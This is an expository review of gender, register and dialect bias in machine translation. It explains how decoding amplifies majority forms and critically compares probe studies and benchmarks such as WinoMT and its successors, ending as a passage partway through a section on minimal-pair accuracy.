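# Gender, register and dialect bias in neural machine translation: the evidence and the benchmarks

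## Why translation forces choices of gender, register and dialect

Machine translation software converts text from one human language into another, and people use it for web pages, medical instructions, subtitles and private messages. Google Translate's Android app alone has more than a billion users (Moorkens, Way and Lankford, 2025, *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*). Translation is hard partly because languages require speakers to specify different things. An English speaker can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender, and can say "you" to a toddler or a judge. A translator into Spanish usually has to specify the doctor's gender and choose between a formal and an informal "you".

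Translation software has to choose a gender, register or dialect when the source text doesn't specify one. For two decades researchers have recorded systems that use masculine forms by default, assign gender to occupations by stereotype, make an author's style less distinctive and favour the dominant regional variety of a language. All of this is usually called bias, though the word covers several different faults.

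### What English leaves out

The English question "Are you the doctor?" has at least four correct translations into Spanish: *¿Eres el doctor?*, *¿Eres la doctora?*, *¿Es usted el doctor?* and *¿Es usted la doctora?* The translator has to choose between the masculine *el doctor* and the feminine *la doctora*, because standard Spanish has no neutral form, and nothing in the English favours either. The translator also has to choose between two words for a single "you", and the verb changes with the pronoun. In most of Spain, *tú* is for friends, relatives and children, and *usted* is for strangers and people the speaker should address formally. The English doesn't settle this choice either. Dialect adds more translations, because Argentinian Spanish uses *sos* instead of *eres*.

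German splits the question in much the same way. The doctor is *der Arzt* or *die Ärztin*, and "you" is informal *du* or formal *Sie*, which gives a range from *Bist du der Arzt?* to *Sind Sie die Ärztin?*

The gender problem disappears in Japanese, where *isha* (doctor) applies to anyone, but the translator must choose a level of politeness instead. To ask "Are you a doctor?", a speaker might say *Isha na no?* among intimates, *Oisha-san desu ka?* in ordinary polite speech, or *Oisha-san de irasshaimasu ka?* to show deference. Honorifics convey the respect, here the prefix *o-*, the suffix *-san* and above all the verb. The word "you" is normally omitted, and its dictionary equivalent, *anata*, can sound rude to a superior. These choices of address and politeness belong to register, the level of formality and style of a text.

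*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts languages into three groups by how they express gender. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, mark it only in a few words, mostly for relatives. Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, distinguish "he" from "she" and "mother" from "father" but don't mark gender on most other words. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, German and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles and adjectives agree with it. The class is arbitrary for objects (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it normally follows the person's gender. "A good friend" in Spanish is *un buen amigo* or *una buena amiga*, and all three words mark the friend's gender.

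Translating into English can also force a choice of gender. The Turkish pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she", so an English translator of *O bir doktor* has to pick one. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, wrote that the service had historically made the doctor a man and, in the matching sentence, the nurse a woman. Some Turkish sentences have no pronoun, such as *Biliyor mu?*, which can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Johnson, an engineer on the product, estimated that about 10% of the Turkish text people typed into it was ambiguous in this way. Register distinctions, by contrast, can be lost in English. Spanish *tú* and *usted* both become "you", and a translator who wants to keep the difference has to show it another way, such as by adding "sir" or using more formal phrasing.

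Dialect is a harder choice to see, because people who write the dominant variety of a language rarely notice that they have chosen it. The standard variety is the codified form that schools teach and publishers print; dialects differ from it in grammar and vocabulary as well as accent. In Modern Standard Arabic, "Are you the doctor?", put to a man, is *Hal anta aṭ-ṭabīb?* In Cairo it is more like *Inta id-duktūr?* (Arabic marks gender even on "you", so the pronoun would change in both if the question were put to a woman.) A system that translates "into Arabic" has to choose between such varieties. In 2025 the organisers of the field's main annual contest made Egyptian Arabic a separate target language (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

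Human translators face the same gaps. Daphne du Maurier never states the cook's gender in *Rebecca*, so translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the character a man or a woman, as Savoldi and colleagues recount. But a human translator can read the rest of the book, write to the author or rephrase. Different translators will also make different choices, while a single system tends to make the same choice every time because of how it produces text.

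### How a system settles the choice

A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network trained on parallel text, a very large number of sentences paired with human translations. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to those translations. To translate a new sentence, the network writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of the items chosen at each step.

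As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system has written *¿Es usted* and gives the article *el* a probability of 0.7 and *la* 0.3. If the matching noun then follows with probability 0.98, the masculine continuation scores 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69, and the feminine one about 0.29, so the article practically decides the gender. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, found that article and noun agreed in gender in 97% to 100% of the translations they checked.

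The system then has to turn probabilities into one sentence, and most NMT systems look for the most likely one. Because they cannot score every possible sentence, they use beam search, which keeps only a handful of the best partial translations at each step and extends those. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) note in *First the Worst* that this search for the most likely output amplifies the model's existing demographic biases.

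This amplification can occur even when a network learns the proportions in its training text perfectly. Suppose translators turned an English "doctor" of unstated gender into *doctor* 700 times and *doctora* 300 times. A network that learned this perfectly would give the masculine a probability of 70%. If it then picked the likelier form in each of a hundred new sentences, it would write *doctor* every time. The table extends the example to other occupations and compares always taking the likeliest form with sampling, in which the system draws each word at random according to its probability.

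| Occupation (all numbers invented) | Masculine in past translations | Masculine if the system always takes the likeliest form | Masculine if the system samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 70% | 100% | about 70% |
| teacher | 45% | 0% | about 45% |
| nurse | 10% | 0% | about 10% |

In real text the figure would be close to 100% but not exactly 100%, since other words in a sentence change the probabilities. In the teacher row, a nearly even split becomes the same choice every time, so the distortion is greatest where people disagreed most. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024), which compares the sentence structures of machine and human translations, reports a similar pattern: beam search favoured the common structure most strongly when that structure made up about half of the training examples. It favoured that structure even where the probabilities the model had learned resembled human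 practice.

The same arithmetic applies to register and dialect. If 60% of past translations use *usted*, a system with no other evidence will always use *usted*. Likewise, if *eres* is more common than *sos*, the system will never use *sos*, the Argentinian form.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared the English pronouns produced by beam search and by sampling in translations from German. Where the human reference had "she", sampling also produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search often replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones and never did the reverse. Because beam search normally yields much better translations, the researchers stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data, so that the two systems would be of equal quality. A model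 trained so briefly may have learned little beyond which pronouns are common, which could explain some of the gap.

A second result from the same paper does not have this weakness. When fully trained models translated into German, search increased the share of *sie* over *er*. *Sie* is the more frequent word because it means "they" and, when capitalised, the formal "you", as well as "she". Search favoured the majority form, which in this case was feminine.

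Sampling translations instead of searching for the likeliest one is not an easy fix. The fully trained model of Roberts and colleagues scored 14 points higher with search than with sampling on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. A system that sampled could also make the same doctor a man in one sentence and a woman in the next. Some recent systems choose from a pool of candidate translations instead. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models vote on pairs of candidates, so the output need not be the single likeliest sequence. A minority form could therefore win, but models with the same learned preferences could just as well vote it down.

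### From early reports to large language models

The gender problem is older than neural translation. Savoldi and colleagues trace the first account of it to a 2004 manual analysis of English–German systems. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger brought it to a wider public in *Nature* (Schiebinger, 2014). She had run Spanish newspaper interviews through Google Translate, which repeatedly called her "he", and she attributed this to "he" being more common on the web than "she". Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project she founded, puts the ratio at two to one. That is close to the 70% in the invented example, and far too low to explain a near-uniform "he" unless the system amplifies the imbalance.

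The technology has since changed twice, from statistical systems to NMT and then to large language models (LLMs). An NMT system is built only to translate, and typically has an encoder that reads the source and a decoder that writes the target. An LLM is a general text generator that translates when a user tells it to, sometimes after extra training on translation. It learns mostly from ordinary text and, as Moorkens and colleagues point out, does not need large amounts of parallel text for each language pair. A user can also tell it to address the reader as *usted*, whereas a conventional NMT system cannot take that instruction unless its builders added a way to do so. Most of the 36 systems entered in the 2025 contest used LLMs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best overall. Kocmi and colleagues still list gender choice and agreement among the weaknesses of the leading systems in particular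 language pairs. Direct comparisons have given mixed results. Kappl's *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) found OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini more accurate on gender than five commercial translation services when the source was German. An earlier paper by the Manna group, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), found no general advantage for LLMs over encoder-decoder systems in translating English into Italian.

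### What counts as bias, and who is harmed

Savoldi and colleagues call a translation model biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Isolated mistakes therefore don't count, and calling a model unfair requires a judgement about what it should have done, which researchers have often skipped. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found many of them vague about which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. It helps to separate four faults in translation, because each needs its own test and a system can improve on one without improving on the others.

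The plainest gender error is a wrong form despite a gender cue, a word in the source that settles the gender. Kappl shows Google Translate turning the German *Die Managerin*, a female manager, into the Spanish masculine *El gerente*, which any bilingual reader can recognize as an error. Men can be misgendered too. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated a sentence in which "he" refers to a housekeeper but used the Italian feminine *la governante*. The sentence comes from WinoMT, a test set built for such cases.

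When the source gives no gender cue, no single translation is wrong, so bias shows only in the totals across many translations. Manna and colleagues tested open LLMs by replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and counting the gendered job titles in the translations. Depending on the model and the target language, 69% to 93% of those titles were masculine. The model that followed gender cues best also had the strongest masculine default.

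People can disagree about what the tally should be. It could be an even split or match the real share of women in each job, or the system could show the user both forms. Some, including the Real Academia Española, which codifies standard Spanish, defend the masculine as a generic form that includes everyone. The measurement is valid under any of these views, but whether the result counts as unfair depends on which one the reader holds.

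A translation can lose the author's style even when each sentence is translated well, because amplification makes rare words and constructions rarer, just as it does with rare gender forms. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compares 12 systems translating English into French and Spanish and finds that frequent words became more frequent and a very large number of rare ones disappeared. The older statistical systems kept more variety than the neural ones. *Machine Translationese* (2021) reports a loss of richness in both vocabulary and word forms for the same languages.

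Some speakers also get lower-quality translations. Someone who writes in a dialect may get more errors than someone who writes the standard variety, and someone who needs a translation into a dialect may get the standard variety instead. Researchers find this by comparing whole translations between groups of users, so a test that looks only at job titles will miss it.

Two kinds of harm can follow. Blodgett and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, use the term representational harm for cases where a system shows a group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. A translation that turns every female scientist into a man causes representational harm by making women invisible. A system that makes every nurse a woman also does so, but by stereotyping, so more feminine forms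 would not help.

The two papers classify unequal quality differently. Blodgett and colleagues count differences in performance between groups as representational harm. Savoldi and colleagues treat translation as a service and therefore as a resource, so a woman who has to correct the masculine forms in her translated biography has received less of it. The second view makes the loss measurable in time and money, and *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting a translation into feminine forms took more time and effort. Such measurements were rare when Blodgett and colleagues did their survey. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

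## Probes with sentences that leave gender open

Some experiments use sentences from languages whose pronouns carry no gender, such as the Turkish *O bir doktor* ("he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor"). Researchers put hundreds of occupations into the frame "[pronoun] is a [occupation]", run the sentences through a translation system and count how often "he" and "she" come out. The method is cheap, needs no human translators and works on commercial systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The difficulty is that neither pronoun is wrong, so the researcher has to decide what a fair count would be.

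### The first large counts

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into template sentences in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Malay, Japanese, Yoruba and Basque, and translated them into English with Google Translate. On average, Google Translate used a masculine pronoun in 58.9% of the sentences, a feminine one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the figures were 71.6% masculine and 4.2% feminine, and for healthcare jobs they were 49.6% and 23.3%. The results varied greatly by source language, with "she" in 34% of the translations from Hungarian but under 4% of those from Malay.

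Prates and colleagues argued that a tool trained on human text will inherit some of society's inequality, and counted it as biased only if it exaggerated that inequality. Women held 35.9% of the jobs in the average occupation, about three times the 11.8% share of feminine pronouns in the translations. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the 11.8% is a share of all translations, including unreadable ones and those with neutral pronouns. Among translations with "he" or "she", 16.6% had "she", still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

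One of the paper's Hungarian examples, *ő egy ápolónő*, became "she's a nurse", but *ápolónő* ends in *nő*, "woman", so the sentence does state the nurse's gender. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, removed such words from their list of 742 Hungarian occupations. They also noticed that adding a capital letter or dropping the optional article could change the pronoun Google Translate chose, so a result from one template may not hold for another.

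Korean, which Prates and colleagues left out, got its own test a year later. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, combined 735 occupations and 324 words of praise or criticism with an informal or a formal way of saying "he or she", each with and without a politeness ending. That made 4,236 sentences, which they ran through Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao Translator. They scored each group of sentences with a formula:

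*P* = √(*p*<sub>w</sub> × *p*<sub>m</sub> + *p*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>w</sub>, *p*<sub>m</sub> and *p*<sub>n</sub> are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. A system that always wrote "the person" would score 1, one that split evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.5, and one that always wrote "he" would score 0. A higher score therefore means less bias, even though the average over all groups is called the "translation gender bias index". Google Translate scored 0.30, Papago 0.25 and Kakao 0.12. In the occupation sentences, Google Translate wrote "she" 6.9% of the time and almost never used a neutral form.

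The formula uses only totals, so it cannot detect stereotyping. A system that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man would score 0.5 if the test had equal numbers of each, the same as a system that chose either gender with equal probability. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a rise in feminine pronouns may mean only that stereotypes have overridden the masculine default.

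Their most striking result was that Google Translate wrote "she" in 20% of the sentences with the informal pronoun, *kyay*, but in none of the 2,118 with the formal phrase *ku salam*, "the person". The researchers suggest this is because formal texts mention men more often. A simpler possibility is that the systems were influenced by *ku*, which on its own means "he".

These counts are out of date. In December 2018 Google began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for some single sentences, and the technology behind all these services has changed since. Recent probes apply the same design to newer systems and to target languages in which the noun itself takes a gender.

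### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Deniz Albayrak's WinoTR adapts the English test set WinoMT to Turkish. It appeared in the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). The set contains 4,752 sentences about pairs of people, such as a developer who argues with a designer. A third of the sentences give no gender. The others include the word for "man" or "woman", which fits or contradicts the occupation's stereotype. In mid-2025, DeepL, Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the whole set into German and Spanish.

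Without a gender cue, the gender of the translated occupation matched the stereotype in 62.9% of cases, with little difference among DeepL (64.4%), Google Translate (63.5%) and GPT-4o (60.8%). Much of this may come from defaulting to the masculine. WinoMT balances men's and women's occupations, so a system that made every occupation masculine would match the stereotype about half of the time. Results for individual occupations support this explanation. Lawyers, doctors and mechanics were translated as masculine in at least 99.5% of cases, while editors, tailors and writers, which the list classes as women's jobs, were never translated as feminine.

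The 62.9% is also based on incomplete data. The software that matched each Turkish occupation to its German or Spanish counterpart produced a usable result for only about 57% of the translations. If all the missing ones fitted the stereotype, the true figure would be 79%, and if none did it would be 36%. Neither extreme is likely, but more translations were lost for some occupations than for others. Albayrak also recorded the gender as masculine when every matching method failed, which may inflate the masculine share.

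The systems Albayrak tested responded to gender cues, though too weakly to get most of the stereotype-breaking sentences right. Cues that fitted the stereotype raised the share of stereotypical translations from 62.9% to 75.4%, and cues that contradicted it lowered the share to 50.7%. These shifts are almost equal, so they cancel out in the average, which was 63.0% with a cue. Albayrak therefore reports virtually no effect and concludes that the preference persists whatever the input, but the design can't support that conclusion.

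*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) adapts WinoMT to Basque. The resulting dataset, WinoMTeus, has 1,827 sentences, which GPT-4o translated from English and the researchers corrected and adjusted to Basque life. Fifteen systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5 and several built for Basque, translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. The researchers compared the results with July 2025 labour statistics for the Basque Country.

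The first test was whether occupations with more women got more feminine translations. The correlation was highest for GPT-5 in Spanish, at 0.49, and for NLLB-200, an open NMT model, in French, at 0.43. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM, had the lowest in both languages, at 0.07 and 0.16. However, a correlation doesn't measure the overall share of feminine translations. A system that translated 10% of nurses and 1% of carpenters as women could correlate well with reality while translating nearly everyone as a man.

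Murillo and colleagues measured the level of bias with a score called GRAPE. Mastromichalakis and colleagues had introduced it in *Assumed Identities* (2025), along with GAMBIT, a dataset of occupations whose gender the text leaves open. GRAPE divides the share of masculine (or feminine) forms a system writes by the share in a reference distribution and subtracts 1. A score of 0 means the two shares are equal, 1 means the system writes the form twice as often as expected, and −1 means it never writes it. All the systems favoured the masculine. The largest masculine score in Spanish, 23.4, was for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque Country. Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine, with a feminine score of just 0.18.

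GRAPE scores are hard to compare across occupations. A system that always uses the masculine scores 27.6 for housekeepers, because only 3.5% of them are men. The same system scores 0.18 for an occupation that is 85% male. In the Basque results, the five occupations with the highest masculine scores rank in the same order as their shares of women, so the ranking reflects the labour market as much as the systems.

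The Basque team also tested translation into Basque. Basque rarely marks gender, so these translations can seldom get gender wrong, but their quality might still depend on whether the source is about a man or a woman. The team's second dataset, FLORES+Gender, consists of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from real texts, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Quality differed little between the two versions. Of 60 comparisons across systems, languages and two automatic scores, five were statistically significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance. Three of the five favoured masculine sentences and two favoured feminine ones. Some systems did better with the Spanish generic masculine, as in *los parisinos* for Parisians in general, than with *las parisinas*, perhaps because the generic form is much more common in their training data.

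*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) contains 3,950 items in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani for translation into English. Each item mentions two people of different genders. One Turkish item means "Sally and Adam are rivals. He or she runs faster." The context settles who is meant in 1,567 items, a stereotype might influence the choice in 1,593, and there is no cue in the other 790.

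| Share of translations | Google Translate | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype possible: "he" | 75.3% | 60.2% |
| Stereotype possible: "she" | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| Nothing points either way: "he" | 68.2% | 49.9% |
| Nothing points either way: "she" | 29.1% | 32.4% |

Both systems used "he" more often than "she" even when no stereotype was involved, and stereotypes widened the gap. Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership and 2.8 times as often in sentences about traits associated with women. An even split is easier to defend as the fair result here than in the occupation templates, because each sentence names one man and one woman, so the share of women in any job is irrelevant.

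Zahraei and Emami apply a stricter standard, counting only the pronoun "one" as correct, as in "One runs faster", and treating "they" as an error because it could refer to both people. GPT-4 wrote "they" in 13% of the stereotype items, and many English readers would accept some of those. The researchers also trained mBART-50, an open NMT model, on part of the dataset. Its use of neutral pronouns in the stereotype items of the test portion rose from under 1% to 93%, while its general translation quality fell slightly. Part of that gain comes from the model learning to write "one", which few English speakers would choose.

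Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, found the same default in a smaller test of newer services, which translated 175 constructed sentences into five languages. ChatGPT offered alternative gendered versions more often, but its main translation leaned towards the masculine much as Google's did.

### Measuring how sure the system is

A count of final translations may not show whether a model gave the masculine a probability of 51% or 99%, so Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) measured the probabilities in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They assume that a fair system should have low uncertainty about gender when the source gives a cue and high uncertainty when it doesn't.

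The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives the masculine and the feminine 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it falls to 0.47 bits, and at 100% it is zero. To estimate entropy, they had each model translate every sentence 128 times, drawing words at random according to their probabilities. They then compared English sentences that contain "he" or "she" with versions that contain "they". The score is the entropy with "he" or "she" minus the entropy with "they", divided by the average of the two. A fair system should score below zero.

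One test sentence is about a mechanic who calls to say that "they had completed the repair". OPUS-MT, an open NMT model, made the mechanic a man in all 128 Spanish translations. When the English had "she", it made the mechanic a woman in 43 of the 128. The model was more certain when the English left the mechanic's gender open than when the English specified it. Averaged over the whole test set, OPUS-MT and another NMT model, M2M100, were also more certain without a gender cue than with one in Spanish and French. Tower+, an LLM adapted for translation, was more certain with a cue in all four target languages tested, as a fair system should be. In French its entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 2.72 with a cue and 3.46 without.

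Those values exceed 1 bit because the main version of the measure uses a second neural network to compare the meanings of whole translations, so it responds to any variation in the output, not only gender. "They" can also be plural, so some of Tower+'s extra uncertainty may be about whether one person or several repaired the machine. Staliūnaitė and colleagues show that, for sentences with a cue, a related score ranked models much as ordinary gender accuracy did (a correlation of −0.84, where a lower related score is better). That check covers only sentences with a correct answer. The correlation was not significant on a second dataset, nor was it for the version that counts genders directly.

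The measure could be useful to developers because it reveals a gender preference before that preference makes the system's output uniform. But a user sees only one translation, and even when the system's uncertainty about the mechanic's gender is appropriate, it still has to write *el mecánico* or *la mecánica*.

### Which benchmark is right

Farkas and Németh show most clearly that the measured error rate depends on the benchmark, because they judged one set of translations by several. They used Google Translate in April 2020 to translate 742 Hungarian sentences into English, and counted a pronoun as wrong if it did not match the majority gender of the occupation. By the Hungarian census 35% of the pronouns were wrong, and by US labour statistics 44%, although the US figures cover fewer occupations. They also asked 1,000 Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine 100 of the occupations seemed.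 On those 100, 30% of the pronouns were wrong by the census but only 20% by public perception, so the translations matched people's perceptions of the occupations more closely than the census data.

Their figures imply that Google Translate wrote "he" for 80 of the 100 occupations and "she" for 20. This is a large bias compared with an even split, but a smaller one compared with the survey, in which 34 occupations counted as feminine. If the standard is a gender-neutral translation, all 100 are wrong. The bias was masculine under every benchmark that distinguishes men from women. Google Translate wrote "he" where the benchmark called for "she" in 17 of the 20 errors by the survey and 77% of the errors by the census. The masculine bias is therefore a secure finding, but its size depends on the benchmark.

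For other outputs, even the existence of bias depends on the benchmark. An example is a system that always writes "he" for carpenters and lawyers and "she" for teachers and nurses. According to the 2024 US figures in another paper in the EAMT volume, which presents a Chinese challenge set, women make up 4.2% of carpenters, 42.0% of lawyers, 77.7% of teachers and 86.8% of registered nurses.

| Benchmark | What a fair system would write | Verdict on the imagined system |
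|---|---|---|
| Even split over the whole list | "She" in 50% of sentences | Unbiased (50%) |
| Women's average share of the jobs, as in Prates and colleagues | "She" in 53% of sentences | Almost unbiased (50%) |
| Majority gender of each occupation, as in Farkas and Németh | "He" for carpenters and lawyers, "she" for teachers and nurses | Unbiased |
| Women's share within each occupation, as GRAPE allows | "She" for 42% of lawyers, and so on | Biased: "he" for lawyers 72% too often |
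| Equal odds for each occupation, as in Staliūnaitė and colleagues | "He" and "she" equally often for every job | As biased as possible |
| Neutral wording, as in Zahraei and Emami | "One" in every sentence | Wrong every time |

The majority standard is the most lenient because it accepts amplification. A system that always uses "he" for a profession that is 58% male counts as unbiased. Farkas and Németh adopted this standard because a system that gives one answer per sentence cannot match a 60–40 split. They compare it instead with the best that such a system could do. If 60% of the workers in an occupation are women, "she" fails to represent the other 40% and gets 40 error points, while "he" gets 60. The bias score is the excess error divided by the lowest possible error, so "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5.

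Suppose a source text mentions 100 lawyers, 42 of them women, but never gives their gender. If the system always writes "he", it misgenders 42 people, all of them women. If it tosses a coin for each lawyer, it misgenders 50 on average, 21 women and 29 men. If it writes "she" 42% of the time, it misgenders about 49 on average, split evenly between women and men. Someone who wants the fewest errors will therefore prefer always choosing the majority gender, while someone who wants women and men to face the same risk will prefer the coin.

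Another problem with labour statistics is that the people in translated texts are not a random sample of workers. A novel, a news report and a letter from a clinic each have their own mix of men and women, which no census records. The statistics also differ by country, and a Hungarian sentence translated into English may be about someone in Hungary, in an English-speaking country or somewhere else.

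Cho and colleagues gave neutral wording the top score because it misgenders nobody. They note, however, that if an earlier sentence has established that the person is a woman, "the person" discards information that the reader should have. An English translation can use "they" or repeat the noun. In Spanish or German the occupation itself usually has a gender, so a neutral translation requires rewording the sentence.

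## Test sentences that state the gender: WinoMT and its successors

When a sentence states the gender, there is a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes and the choice of benchmark no longer matters. The best-known test of this kind is WinoMT, a challenge set (a collection of sentences built to test one behaviour) with 3,888 English sentences. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, assembled it from two older tests of whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to.

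A typical test sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." It mentions two people by job title and gives the gender of one with a pronoun. Here "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman, but the nurse's gender is unknown. About 95% of the time, people agree on whom the pronoun refers to.

The person in question is a man in 1,826 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and referred to as "they" in 240. The set also balances stereotypes, with 1,584 sentences in which the person's gender matches the majority in the occupation in US labour statistics, such as a female nurse, and 1,584 in which it does not, such as a female doctor. The other 720 sentences belong to neither group.

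### From a translation to a score

Suppose a system's Spanish translation of the doctor sentence begins *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera*. A program called fast_align matches the English words to the Spanish ones and pairs "the doctor" with *el doctor*. A second program, which analyses Spanish grammar, labels *el doctor* as masculine. The doctor in the English sentence is a woman, so the translation counts as wrong. A correct one would begin *La doctora le pidió a la enfermera*.

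The test doesn't check the gender of the nurse, which the system translated as female without any evidence. The rest of the sentence doesn't show the doctor's gender, because the Spanish pronoun *le* can mean "him" or "her", so readers would take the doctor for a man.

The method needs no human translations, so researchers can extend it to any language that has a reliable grammar analyser. But the automatic labels contain some errors, and they agreed with native speakers' judgements 87% of the time.

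Stanovsky and colleagues report three scores. Accuracy is the share of all sentences in which the person has the right gender. The other two are differences between groups:

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = F1(stereotypical) − F1(anti-stereotypical)

F1 combines precision and recall. For the masculine, precision (*P*) is the share of people translated as men who are men in the source, and recall (*R*) is the share of men in the source who are translated as men. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. A positive ΔG means that the system does better on men than on women, and a positive ΔS means that it does better when the gender fits the stereotype.

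A system that always uses the masculine gets the 1,826 masculine sentences right and all the others wrong, an accuracy of 47%. Its masculine recall is 1 and its masculine precision is 0.47, which gives a masculine F1 of 0.64. Its feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG is 64 points. ΔS is 0 because men make up half the people in both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences.

A system that ignores the pronoun and follows the stereotype for each job gets all 1,584 stereotypical sentences right and all 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones wrong. The other 720 come in matching versions with "he", "she" and "they", and the system gets one version in three right, or 240. Its total is 1,824, which is also 47%.

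| Imagined system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 47% | 64 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 47% | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin for each person | 47% | 0 | 0 |

None of these systems uses the pronoun, and accuracy does not distinguish between them. The highest realistic score is also below 100%, because the right answer for the 240 "they" sentences is "neutral" and most of the target languages have no ordinary neutral form for a job title. A system that made no other mistakes would score about 94%.

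### The first results, and the 2020 contest

Stanovsky and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. Amazon did not offer Ukrainian, which left 31 combinations of system and language. In 15 of them accuracy was below 47%, worse than the system would have scored by always using the masculine. This is partly because the test counts a translation as wrong when the evaluation software cannot identify a gender. The highest accuracy was Microsoft's 74.1% in German.

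ΔS was positive in all 31 combinations, and ΔG in all but one. Some results were close to those of the imagined systems. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had an accuracy of 47.0%, a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of 5.3, much like a system that always writes the masculine. Amazon's Hebrew translations had a similar accuracy, 50.5%, but a ΔG of 10.3 and a ΔS of 47.3, so their errors followed stereotypes. Two academic models that had recently led their field had accuracies of 49.4% in French and 52.5% in German.

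These figures are now useful as a baseline, since the services they describe have changed completely. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, soon ran the test on 19 entries to that year's translation contest and on four commercial services. They kept German and Russian and added Czech and Polish.

| Target language | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
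|---|---|---|
| Czech | 49.9% | 83.6% |
| German | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| Polish | 46.1% | 71.2% |
| Russian | 34.1% | 47.7% |

The Czech and Polish figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers dropped the "they" sentences and a few occupations that these languages cannot express in both genders. The software failed to identify a gender in about 13% of the Russian translations, compared with less than 2% in the other languages. The highest score, in Czech, went to a system from Charles University in Prague that was trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this taught it to connect pronouns with the people they refer to.

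Again, every system did better on stereotypical sentences. Systems with higher BLEU scores tended to have higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.66) and a smaller gap between men and women, but a slightly larger ΔS. A low ΔS alone does not show that a system is fair, because a system that translates almost everyone as a man rarely varies gender by occupation. One weak system had a ΔS of only 4.3 in Polish but a ΔG of 50.3. As systems improve, they seem to learn feminine forms first for the jobs in which those forms are common, which reduces the masculine default but widens the stereotype gap.

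Some of the errors come partly from the language itself. Polish dictionaries list no feminine form for 16 of the test's nouns, including "mechanic", "surgeon" and "engineer". Speakers can put *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun instead. The researchers accepted this, but the systems still marked a woman correctly in only 1.5% of such cases.

### Counting pairs instead of sentences

A system can get a female librarian right because it uses the word "she" or because it makes every librarian a woman. ΔS shows that some guessing is going on but not how often the system actually responds to the pronoun. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter count for this purpose. They took the WinoMT sentences in pairs that are identical except for the pronoun:

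- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books."
- The same sentence with "he".

A system earns credit for a pair only if it gets both sentences right, here with *la bibliotecaria* in one Italian translation and *il bibliotecario* in the other. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the share of the roughly 1,580 pairs in which both translations are correct.

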